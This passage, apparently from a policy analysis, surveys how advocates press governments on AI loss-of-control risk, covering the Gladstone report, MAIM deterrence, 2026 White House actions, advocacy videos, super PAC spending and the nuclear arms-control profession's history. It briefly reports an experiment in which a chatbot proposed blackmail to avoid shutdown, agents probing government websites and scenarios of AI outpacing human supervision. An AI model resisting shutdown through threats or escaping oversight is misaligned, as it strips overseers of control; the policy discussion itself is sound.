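The official can agree to this without a new law and without believing that AI will kill everyone, but an exercise would not stop a company from building the agent. Egan and colleagues go somewhat further and want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, to lead on AI risk across government. They also want officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary arrangements fail.

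Advocates can also make loss of control familiar to officials by presenting it as something an enemy could cause. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) explains that an attacker could tamper with a military AI system so that its goals depart from what commanders intended, and that this could lead to loss of control as the armed forces come to depend on such systems. The defence authorization act it discusses requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models, so advocates have an office to take this warning to. The argument is sound, but it leaves out the case that worries most advocates, in which a system acts against its developers' wishes without any attacker having tampered with it. An official who hears only this argument might reasonably conclude that good defences against hackers are enough.

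### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* proposed an interagency committee. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A revised version became law that December as part of the annual defence authorization act, a must-pass bill. The final text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6*, instead requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate a risk assessment with senior officials from across the government, including the national security adviser, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and NASA.

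The act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It names pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes among its examples of global threats, but covers AI only under "emerging technologies". That wording probably made the act easier to pass, since a senator could vote for it without having an opinion about AI. The first report to Congress was due within a year and later ones every ten years, so the second is due in December 2033. That interval is sensible for supervolcanoes but too long for AI.

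The Department of Homeland Security asked a research centre run by the RAND Corporation to assess global catastrophic risks. In the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) gave rough frequencies for some natural hazards. An asteroid about three kilometres across strikes the Earth about every 10 million years, and the largest class of volcanic eruption happens about once in 15,000 years. They gave no figure for AI, called the likelihood of catastrophe "deeply uncertain", and found little evidence or rigorous modelling. They thought AI might make nuclear war and pandemics more dangerous, and might also leave humans without power over their own affairs.

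Willis and colleagues list pausing development until safety protocols are in place as one way to make an AI catastrophe less likely. This is striking in work that Homeland Security funded, although the table lists possible measures without endorsing them all. Under response and recovery, other hazards have entries such as stockpiles and evacuation, but the entry for AI is "not applicable" because nobody knows how the disaster would unfold. Willis and colleagues also recommend that governments develop plans once an assessment has adequate evidence behind it. AI does not yet meet that standard, so an official could cite the assessment as a reason to wait. However, they separately recommend that planners allow for uncertainties that research cannot resolve.

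Security officials have sometimes treated a small chance of catastrophe as reason enough to act. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney held that the government had to act on even a 1 per cent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon. The reporters Sanger and Volz recalled this doctrine in September 2026, just after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of mass extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. By Cheney's standard, that risk would justify action. But Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement, and a government willing to act on every remote danger would need some other way to choose among them.

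### The Gladstone report

In November 2022 the State Department commissioned a $250,000 report from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, specialised in briefing officials on AI safety. The report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), drew on conversations with more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies and AI companies. It describes two dangers: someone could steal an advanced model and use it as a weapon, or developers could lose control of one.

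Harris and colleagues take much of their vocabulary from defence. They compare the risks of AI to those of weapons of mass destruction and propose a framework of "indications and warnings", an intelligence agency's list of observable signs that an attack may be coming. For AI, one sign might be that a company suddenly moves most of its computing power from serving customers to internal research. They also borrow the idea of a breakout timeline, which in nuclear policy is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. They use it for the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a model as good as the best existing one.

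Their example is a regime that would keep an actor at least 18 months, or about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds, away from training an equivalent of GPT-4. If training takes 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in ControlAI's licensing plan, the regulator has to keep unlicensed actors below 10^25 ÷ (4.7 × 10^7), or about 2 × 10^17 FLOP per second. ControlAI's limit for cloud companies is about half that. But developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Each time the requirement halves, the regulator has to halve the limit to preserve the 18 months, so the rule would gradually reach smaller companies.

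The plan starts with steps the president could take alone within three years, such as creating an "AI Observatory" to follow the technology and imposing interim safeguards. Congress would then set up a regulator with licensing powers and make companies and individuals liable for serious harm. Finally, an international agency would check that countries were complying. Harris and colleagues admit that some of the recommendations may be flawed and that too much regulation could harm innovation.

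The State Department put a disclaimer on the report, and an official repeated it to CNN journalist Matt Egan for his March 2024 article, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. The White House responded by praising President Biden's existing executive order. Neither adopted the report's plan, and Congress has not created the proposed regulator. The report did get the word "extinction" into national news alongside the State Department's name. Advocates could cite that coverage in later meetings, provided they did not claim that the department agreed.

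Outside reaction was mixed. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet that he saw a lot of hype but also real threats (*Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, 2024). Some of the evidence was thin. Gladstone had asked staff at leading AI companies for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent, but Gladstone warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident occurred that year, which does not refute the estimates, since even the highest left an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one.

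### Superintelligence Strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had better-known authors. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied data for training models. The paper covers threats from rival states and terrorists, as well as loss of control over AI. In its main loss-of-control scenario, as in the one Wasil and colleagues imagined, AI takes over AI research and progress becomes too fast for people to supervise.

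The first part of the strategy is deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the nuclear powers from attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an equivalent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that if one country gets close to superintelligence, its rivals face disaster whether or not it keeps control of the system, so the rivals will sabotage the project first. Knowing this, no country will make the attempt. The rivals could begin with spying and hidden tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the buildings if those failed.

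The second part, non-proliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track nuclear material. Companies would protect their models from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. Under the third part, competitiveness, the United States would manufacture more of its own AI chips and write laws for AI agents.

The combination can appeal to officials who disagree with each other, because it offers chip factories to China hawks and chip tracking to arms controllers. It also rejects a secret American crash programme, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect would lead to extreme escalation and, at worst, everyone's death. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation* urged policymakers to carry out the strategy. The United States had already been restricting exports of AI chips,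 one part of the strategy, since 2022, so continued restrictions are not evidence that the paper persuaded anyone.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

For MAIM to work, a country has to notice that a rival is close to building superintelligence. A large data centre is easy to see, but from outside it looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a superintelligence. A better algorithm is not visible at all. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge. If a country misses the signs, it acts too late, and if it misreads them, it may attack a harmless project.

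Spies could fill some of the gap. AI companies employ thousands of people, and the poor security that alarmed Harris and colleagues would make the companies easier to watch. But the second part of the strategy asks them to improve their security. Security that made theft much harder would also make spying harder, and rival countries would have to guess what the companies were doing.

Sabotage is harder to attribute than a missile strike, whose origin is usually obvious. If a training run fails because a saboteur quietly corrupted the data, the company may blame its own engineers and start again, in which case its government learns nothing about the danger of going ahead. To deter anyone, the saboteur has to let the victim know what happened, and preferably who did it, which gives the victim a reason to retaliate. A third country could also carry out the attack and leave the two main rivals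 to blame each other.

The sabotage also has to succeed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which says something like MAIM may come about by default, gives three precedents: Allied sabotage of the Nazi nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Sabotage was only one reason Germany never built a bomb, and North Korea built one anyway. The precedents suggest that sabotage can delay a determined government but may not stop it. AI may be a harder target, because a developer can keep copies of a model in several places. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence would probably be temporary. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous project will need less equipment, so it will be harder to find and damage.

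Finally, the attacks must not start a war. *Against racing to AGI* points out that all the important decision-makers would already have to believe in MAIM. A president might regard a strike on a data centre as a limited, stabilising measure, while a general on the other side who had never heard the theory might see it as an attack on the homeland. The paper accepts, however, that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation.

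Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to the critics that powerful countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway. On this view, governments can only try to make it more predictable, for instance by agreeing beforehand what would provoke an attack. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument for the public in Time, likewise says that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and that China or Russia could be expected to do the same in return.

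This is a good answer to the objection that MAIM is dangerous, because the alternative may be just as dangerous. It is a weaker answer to the objection that MAIM would not work. If detection, attribution, effective sabotage and restraint each had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all four would hold only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8^4). Deterrence does not need certainty, and a government may hesitate to build a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars if it has a 50 per cent chance of losing it. But a government that thinks superintelligence would give it lasting dominance, or that its rival is about to build it, may accept those odds.

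### "If we don't win AI"

The main objection to presenting AI as a security issue is that officials may accept that it is a matter of national survival and conclude that their country must build it first. On 10 September 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. Trump said he had none, and that he worried about the position the country would be in "if we don't win AI". According to Sanger and Volz, he added that the United States was leading China by "a pretty good period".

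The reply shows how readily the race comes to mind, but it doesn't show that security framing was the cause. The question was about extinction, and since 2023 companies had been citing China to argue against licensing. Advocates would have had to answer that argument even if they had avoided talking about national security.

A better test is what people in the security world request for themselves. With Honor, a group that supports military veterans in Congress, collected proposals for the next defence authorization act in *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), and two of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). One would add China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. This would tell Congress how far ahead or behind China is, which is what a legislator who wanted to race would want to know. The other would make the Chief Digital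 and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for dealing with the threats AGI poses. That could lead somebody to study loss of control, although the same office also promotes the use of AI in the armed forces.

Some advocates answer the objection by accepting the AI race and arguing about how to run it. Egan and colleagues say that managing risk is a condition for progress, and compare a possible AI disaster to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which set back nuclear energy for decades. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes resilience and risk management part of a competitive strategy. These arguments suit an official who has to defend a safety measure to a president determined to win. They support tests, exercises and incident plans, but not a ban on superintelligence, because a country trying to win the race to build it will not ban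 it.

Britain's experience suggests that a security framing can narrow a government's work on AI without displacing concern about loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. This was a setback for critics who had wanted more attention to AI's present harms. But the institute continued to study loss of control, and its experts wrote the warning on the subject that Andy Burnham read to MPs in November 2026.

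### The White House in the summer and autumn of 2026

Early in the summer of 2026, Trump signed an executive order that let companies voluntarily submit new models for a 30-day safety review. The review did not cover open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

By mid-September the government had heard from about 1,300 AI workers who wanted a slowdown, and from Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Sanger and Volz found almost no substantive response. At a cybersecurity conference in Washington that month, officials talked about the promise of AI on nearly every panel. They sometimes mentioned adversaries who might use it but said little about slowing down. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, framed AI as a security issue only in terms of misuse, speaking of keeping the technology away from "people who would do us harm".

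Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some people in the administration wanted to do more but did not want to cross the president. Michael Garcia, who left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in June, said that technology executives had called Trump when they heard about a possible new policy, and that the policy was then changed or dropped. An advocate could make a perfect case to an official in Garcia's position and still get no action. The calls also bear on the race objection, because they suggest that inaction had causes besides a belief in beating China.

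On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. The two governments planned another exchange by November. Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord on superintelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Trump also promised that day never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

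The incident channel resembles what advocates of emergency planning had requested, and Clayton's appointment gave an intelligence official the leading role that Egan and colleagues had wanted for a testing body. Neither is good evidence that briefings had worked, because OpenAI had disclosed in the preceding weeks that its agents had probed US government websites, and the executives who signed the accord could reach the president without an advocate's help. The accord also included nothing that would stop them from trying to win.

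## Public pressure, cross-party coalitions and campaign money

A legislator who has never thought about superintelligence may still vote for a rule on AI if constituents keep asking for one, a friendly trade union wants it, or a donor might fund an opponent. Without such pressure, even a legislator convinced of the danger by a briefing may do nothing. Advocates have therefore started trying to influence legislators' voters, allies and donors as well. The results are harder to trace than a signature, because an advertisement gives a legislator a new reason to act only if it convinces viewers and they then do something the legislator notices.

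### Messages from constituents

Writing to a representative takes a voter a few minutes, or less if a campaign supplies the text. ControlAI reports that supporters have sent lawmakers more than 195,000 messages. Lawmakers' staff can recognise a template, and a message that took a minute to send is weak evidence that the sender will vote on the issue.

lgonza and the co-author attributed between five and ten of ControlAI's 125 British signatures to emails from constituents. If only a tenth of the 195,000 messages went to British parliamentarians, each of those signatures took about 2,000 to 4,000 messages, whereas the briefings produced about one supporter for every two meetings. This comparison may slightly understate the effect of the emails, because an MP who has heard from a dozen constituents may be readier to accept a meeting, and ControlAI would then credit the signature to the briefing.

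### Paying online creators

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One video that it paid another creator to collaborate on got 1.6 million views, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow got 1.8 million.

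Other groups train creators or pay for their projects. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced video-makers for eight weeks, on condition that 60 per cent of their posts dealt with AI's effects on society. Videos about workplace automation counted, so a fellow could meet the condition without mentioning extinction. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since 2025 and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

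View counts measure how many people started watching, not what they concluded. Green himself leans towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone. Alarming videos also tend to draw more views. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel called Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then drew 10 million views. An advocate who cites the same experiment to a staffer may first have to correct the impression that someone was killed.

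According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which promotes fairness and accountability in AI, thinks money on both sides has polarised the field. In her view, policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. If he is right, the videos have had a large effect for the money spent on them, but Americans also had more immediate reasons to dislike AI, including data centres and the threat to their jobs.

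### The Future of Life Institute's coalition

The Future of Life Institute has sought allies whom politicians of either party would find hard to dismiss. Its October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry both signed, proposed a ban that would be lifted only with scientific agreement and strong public support. The public-support condition helps hold a coalition together because it gives people who distrust scientists a say. It would also make the ban hard to lift, since the statement sets no threshold for that support and doesn't specify who would measure it.

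In early January 2026 about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans at the invitation of Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Institute. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, strategists who had backed Bernie Sanders and pro-Trump commentators. AIChief's *AI's Political Resistance Rises* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, says that the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. Despite their political differences, at least 94 per cent of those present approved of every position they considered.

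The Institute published the result in March as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its five guidelines include keeping humans in charge, preventing a small elite from gathering power, and protecting children and families. The organisations that signed it include the AFL-CIO (America's main federation of trade unions), the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader also signed. The organisers deliberately left out the AI companies, although Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had endorsed the principles that came out of a similar meeting at Asilomar in California in 2017. The 2023 extinction statement, by contrast, was signed by the heads of AI companies, and their signatures are much of the reason it carries weight in a briefing.

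Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the declaration. Her union can ask for protections for schoolchildren, but she expects legislators to feel more pressure if other unions, religious groups and political opponents ask too. The coalition also gives politicians cover, because a Republican can point to the Institute for Family Studies and a Democrat to the AFL-CIO.

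A poll that the Institute ran with Tavern Research in February found that between 69 and 80 per cent of voters supported each principle. As with the polls ControlAI takes to its briefings, agreeing is easy, and few people would oppose protecting children from AI. The signatories would probably disagree about who should enforce the principles and how strictly, and many do not share the Institute's fear of extinction. The declaration is good evidence that AI is not yet a party issue in the way that guns or abortion are. But a teachers' union that wants rules for chatbots in schools might accept a law that provides them and does not restrict the development of superintelligence.

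The Institute has advertised under the slogan "Protect What's Human". It can make voters care about AI, but as a charity it may not support or oppose candidates.

### Humans First and the Trump supporters

Humans First began with the same cross-party idea. Joe Allen, a co-founder who used to report for Bannon's programme War Room, had attended the New Orleans meeting. In March 2026 the group gathered several dozen people in a New York church hall. One of the organisers, Jeremy Ornstein, had become known through his work in the left-wing climate group Sunrise Movement. A month later Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise Trump's rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the cross-party version was a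 great idea in theory, but the left and the right used different words and worked in different ways.

On 18 May the group published a letter from more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful new models before release. Early that summer Trump signed the order that lets companies voluntarily submit models for review. The order dealt with the same subject, but the letter had asked for compulsory approval, and the timing alone does not show that the letter influenced the order.

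Some of Trump's allies called Humans First a front. It grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, whose early money came from Dustin Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes the newsletter The Dossier, claimed that its backers had repackaged a regulatory programme to sell it to conservatives. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, accused the wider effective altruism movement of hiring Republican lobbyists as "cover". The group put the movement's spending at $5.9 billion over six years, but that total includes general grantmaking and left-of-centre political causes, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI.

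Kremer answered that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for several years, that Humans First had become independent before she joined, and that it had taken no money from him. She said she was raising funds herself and had become interested in the subject through stories of chatbots manipulating children. Her answer addresses the claim about Moskovitz but not who paid for the group's first months. The accusation matters because legislators want to know whether a group speaks for voters who might turn against them. Donors can't easily buy Bannon's audience the way they can fund a new group, and he had been attacking the AI companies independently. A list of small donors or a crowd at a town hall would be better evidence of voter support than anything either side has offered.

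### Two rival networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. Supporters of the AI industry launched one, Leading the Future, in August 2025. It wants a light national framework that would override state AI laws. Two former members of Congress who want stronger safeguards, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) covers both launches. Most of the totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own spending figure.

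| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Dario Amodei; Anthropic (not for elections) |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | over $8 million against him | about $15 million for him |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

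That totals about $117 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that a tracker run by the writer Molly White counted only $79 million from AI super PACs in House and Senate races. State elections and general advertising may account for much of the difference.

*AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, from Scripps News, reports that Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that Public First's non-profit arm had raised. But Anthropic barred the use of its gifts on elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. That would leave about $40 million for elections, less than Public First says it spent on the midterms, so either other donors gave more or the spending figure includes issue advertising. The restriction may not have mattered much, because a gift that pays for lobbying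 frees other money for campaigns.

Leading the Future copied its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 a crypto super PAC called Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost his seat, and other politicians noticed. Groups that use this strategy hope to influence legislators even in districts where they spend nothing. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, pointed out that few Americans own cryptocurrency or have strong feelings about it, whereas anger about AI was growing in both parties.

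### Alex Bores's race in New York

In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York State Assembly member, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most powerful models to be more open about safety. He was running for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, and his platform included mandatory safety testing and a possible kill switch.

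The attack advertisements against Bores focused on his former employer, the data company Palantir. Voters who turned against him for that reason were not expressing a view on AI regulation. AI super PACs often leave AI out of their advertisements. The Texas Tribune (2026) found them supporting at least seven congressional candidates in Texas this way, under names such as Defending Our Values PAC.

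The attack also brought in money for Bores. Super PACs that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Besides Public First's network, the donors included the crypto executive Chris Larsen and a group of AI workers. His main opponent, Micah Lasher, had at least $10 million in backing from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, as well as endorsements from the governor and from Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman Lasher had once worked for.

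On 23 June Lasher won with 39 per cent of the vote to Bores's 35, with most ballots counted. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that the backlash had lifted Bores from single figures in the polls to within a few thousand votes of a seat (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10 per cent chance when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 per cent the day before the vote. Over the same period Lasher's chance also rose, from 61 to 68 per cent, while the other candidates' combined chance fell from 29 per cent to about 1, so Bores gained because the contest narrowed to two people. The attack may have helped make him Lasher's main rival, since it turned a local primary into a national story and brought him plenty of favourable coverage.

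The polls show little sign that the money spent for him made much difference at the end. He trailed by nine points in an independent April poll. In the May polls he trailed by four points at most, and he led in some. Much of his supporters' spending came late, and he finished about four points behind, though he might have done worse without that spending.

Transformer concluded that AI safety was not yet a winning issue, but that opposing the industry need not be catastrophic. Bores's primary supports the second conclusion better than the first. He faced more than $8 million in hostile spending and still came second in a crowded field in a wealthy, safely Democratic district, so candidates can withstand such attacks, at least when their own side can outspend the attackers. His defeat is weaker evidence about AI safety as an issue, because Lasher, who won, also promised to regulate AI and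 supported a national moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, Lasher said that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" interested in the race.

Nobody can say how Bores would have done if neither network had spent money on the race. Researchers would need to compare many similar primaries, some with AI money and some without, and even then the results would be hard to interpret because the networks choose races they think they can influence. The race also can't show whether the warning worked on other politicians. The best evidence would be bills that legislators softened or never introduced, which are hard to document.

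The effect on the industry's donors is easier to see. After the primary, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

### The November 2026 results

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of their races in November and Public First's won 59 per cent, but the choice of races explains much of the gap. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how backing safe candidates inflates a win rate. Fairshake boasted of backing the winner in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Sherrod Brown,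 whose defeat in 2024 had been the model for the strategy, returned to the Senate despite $64 million of crypto spending.

The AI networks mostly stayed out of close races that autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had carried the state by 18 points two years earlier.

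Party probably mattered more in these results than a candidate's position on AI. Democrats did well across the country, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes strong national headwinds against Republicans as well as anger at technology companies. Stan cites a Fortune count in which most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost. The losers included Republicans backed by Public First as well as those backed by Leading the Future.

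One result in California is harder to attribute to the national mood, because both candidates were Democrats. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that opposes candidates with AI industry backing, spent $300,000 to support Angela Gonzalez-Torres and paid for a campaign against her opponent, the sitting congressman Jimmy Gomez. Gonzalez-Torres won, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which relays a TechCrunch report. But Gomez may have been vulnerable for other reasons.

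Voters gave a clearer opinion when asked about AI directly. Two-thirds said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But people can oppose a particular data centre because of its noise or electricity use without worrying about superintelligence. Extinction did come up in at least one victory speech. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, accused technology billionaires of building bunkers while warning that their own product might end humanity.

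Public First helped to elect two politicians who wrote major state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California. Wiener also wrote SB 1047. Leading the Future can rely less on some of the candidates it supported. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. The group also spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds in the race for governor of Florida, and he came out in favour of the state rules that its donors oppose.

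NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, as saying that members of Congress will now fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. Even if he is right, Congress may not pass a law. Legislation has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so the industry needs far fewer allies to block a bill than its opponents need to pass one. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, noted after the election that supporters of AI regulation would still need 60 votes in the Senate.

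## How the nuclear non-proliferation profession was built

Field-building trains people who may hold office ten or twenty years later, so it is slower than briefings, letters and campaign money, which are aimed at people already in office. American foundations and universities began training people in nuclear weapons policy on a large scale in the 1970s, building on work that the armed forces had paid for since the Second World War.

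The profession does two overlapping kinds of work. Non-proliferation aims to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, while arms control limits the weapons that countries already have. Both need people who understand physics as well as diplomacy. For example, someone has to work out how an inspector can tell a real warhead from a dummy without learning how to build a real one.

People in the field often move between universities, government and foundations. A foundation funds a university research centre, which spends the money on doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows. Some of the fellows then join a government or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. Years later they may return to a university to teach, or join a foundation and help decide who gets the next grants. Bonnie Jenkins, for example, did research at Harvard with support from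 the MacArthur Foundation, a large grantmaker in Chicago. She later became under secretary of state for arms control and international security, according to the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*.

Governments pay for most of the work. In *Remarks by Joan Rohlfing at Effective Altruism Global* (2021), Rohlfing estimated that the United States spends about $3 billion a year on reducing nuclear risks, including guarding nuclear material and supporting international inspectors. That was about 35 times her estimate of all private giving to non-governmental work. Rohlfing herself moved from nuclear security work at the Defense and Energy departments to become president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. Foundations could never have paid for most of the profession's jobs, but they could pay for training and for people who were free to criticise official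 policy.

### The first arms controllers

The first generation needed little help from foundations. RAND, a research organisation that began in 1946 as a project of the Army Air Forces, employed mathematicians and economists to think about nuclear war. One of them, Albert Wohlstetter, studied how vulnerable American bombers and missiles were to surprise attack. Many physicists of this generation had worked in wartime laboratories, including those that built the atomic bomb, and kept advising the government through summer studies for the armed forces.

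In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler (1992) calls these people an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. A university physics department would not qualify because its members need not want the same policy, and a lobby would qualify only if people accepted its members as authorities on the subject.

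Adler describes the arms controllers as several factions that had enough in common to work together against rivals, such as strategists who thought a nuclear war could be won. Some of the scientists would have preferred disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure, while the economists were more interested in how each side's weapons changed the other side's incentives.

Their most influential idea was that defending cities against missiles could make war more likely. If one superpower could shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation, it might be tempted to strike first, and the other would build more missiles to get through. So they argued that both sides should agree to leave their cities exposed. Most senior officers found this odd, partly because the same reasoning suggested that the United States should not aim its missiles at Soviet ones.

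The idea reached the White House through people who already knew each other. In 1960 a group from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began a seminar on arms control. The economist Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin tried out chapters of their book *Strategy and Arms Control* there, with financial help from the Ford Foundation. Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control* names five members who went on to important posts under President Kennedy, including McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser.

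The ideas also circulated in print through a 1960 special issue of the journal *Dædalus* on arms control. Kennedy called it the "Bible" on the subject, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security*. An enlarged edition sold out its printing of 20,000 copies. According to a 1970 article in The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, a Harvard research centre prodded two other members of the seminar, Walt Rostow and Henry Rowen, into persuading an American negotiator to propose a "hot line" between Washington and Moscow. The Soviet side accepted the proposal.

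Agreement on missile defence took much longer. The Soviet Union paraded what looked like an anti-missile system in 1964, and the United States planned one of its own. American scientists testified against it in Congress. Herman Kahn, who supported the American system, complained that about nine-tenths of the scientists who spoke in public or advised the government part-time on defence opposed it. Meanwhile, American and Soviet scientists discussed the theory at international conferences and, from 1965, in a regular study group. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned nationwide defences.

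Adler argues that the American experts' ideas spread to Moscow and became the basis of the treaty. The meetings took place, and Soviet writers began discussing changes in military doctrine at about the right time. But he also lists other reasons for Soviet leaders to sign. They thought the Americans were ahead in technology, wanted to lock in military parity and hoped to save money. It is therefore reasonable to infer that the meetings had an influence, but this is not established. Part of Adler's research money also came from a Harvard centre that members of the same community had founded, so he was not a complete outsider.

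### Ford pays for university centres

By the early 1970s the arms controllers who had started out during the war were growing old. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who advised the government on disarmament, worried that nobody would replace them. So did Bundy, by then president of the Ford Foundation. According to legend at Harvard, the two sketched a plan for university centres on a napkin over a pitcher of martinis in Aspen, Colorado. Bundy then got the foundation to approve it without most of the usual procedures.

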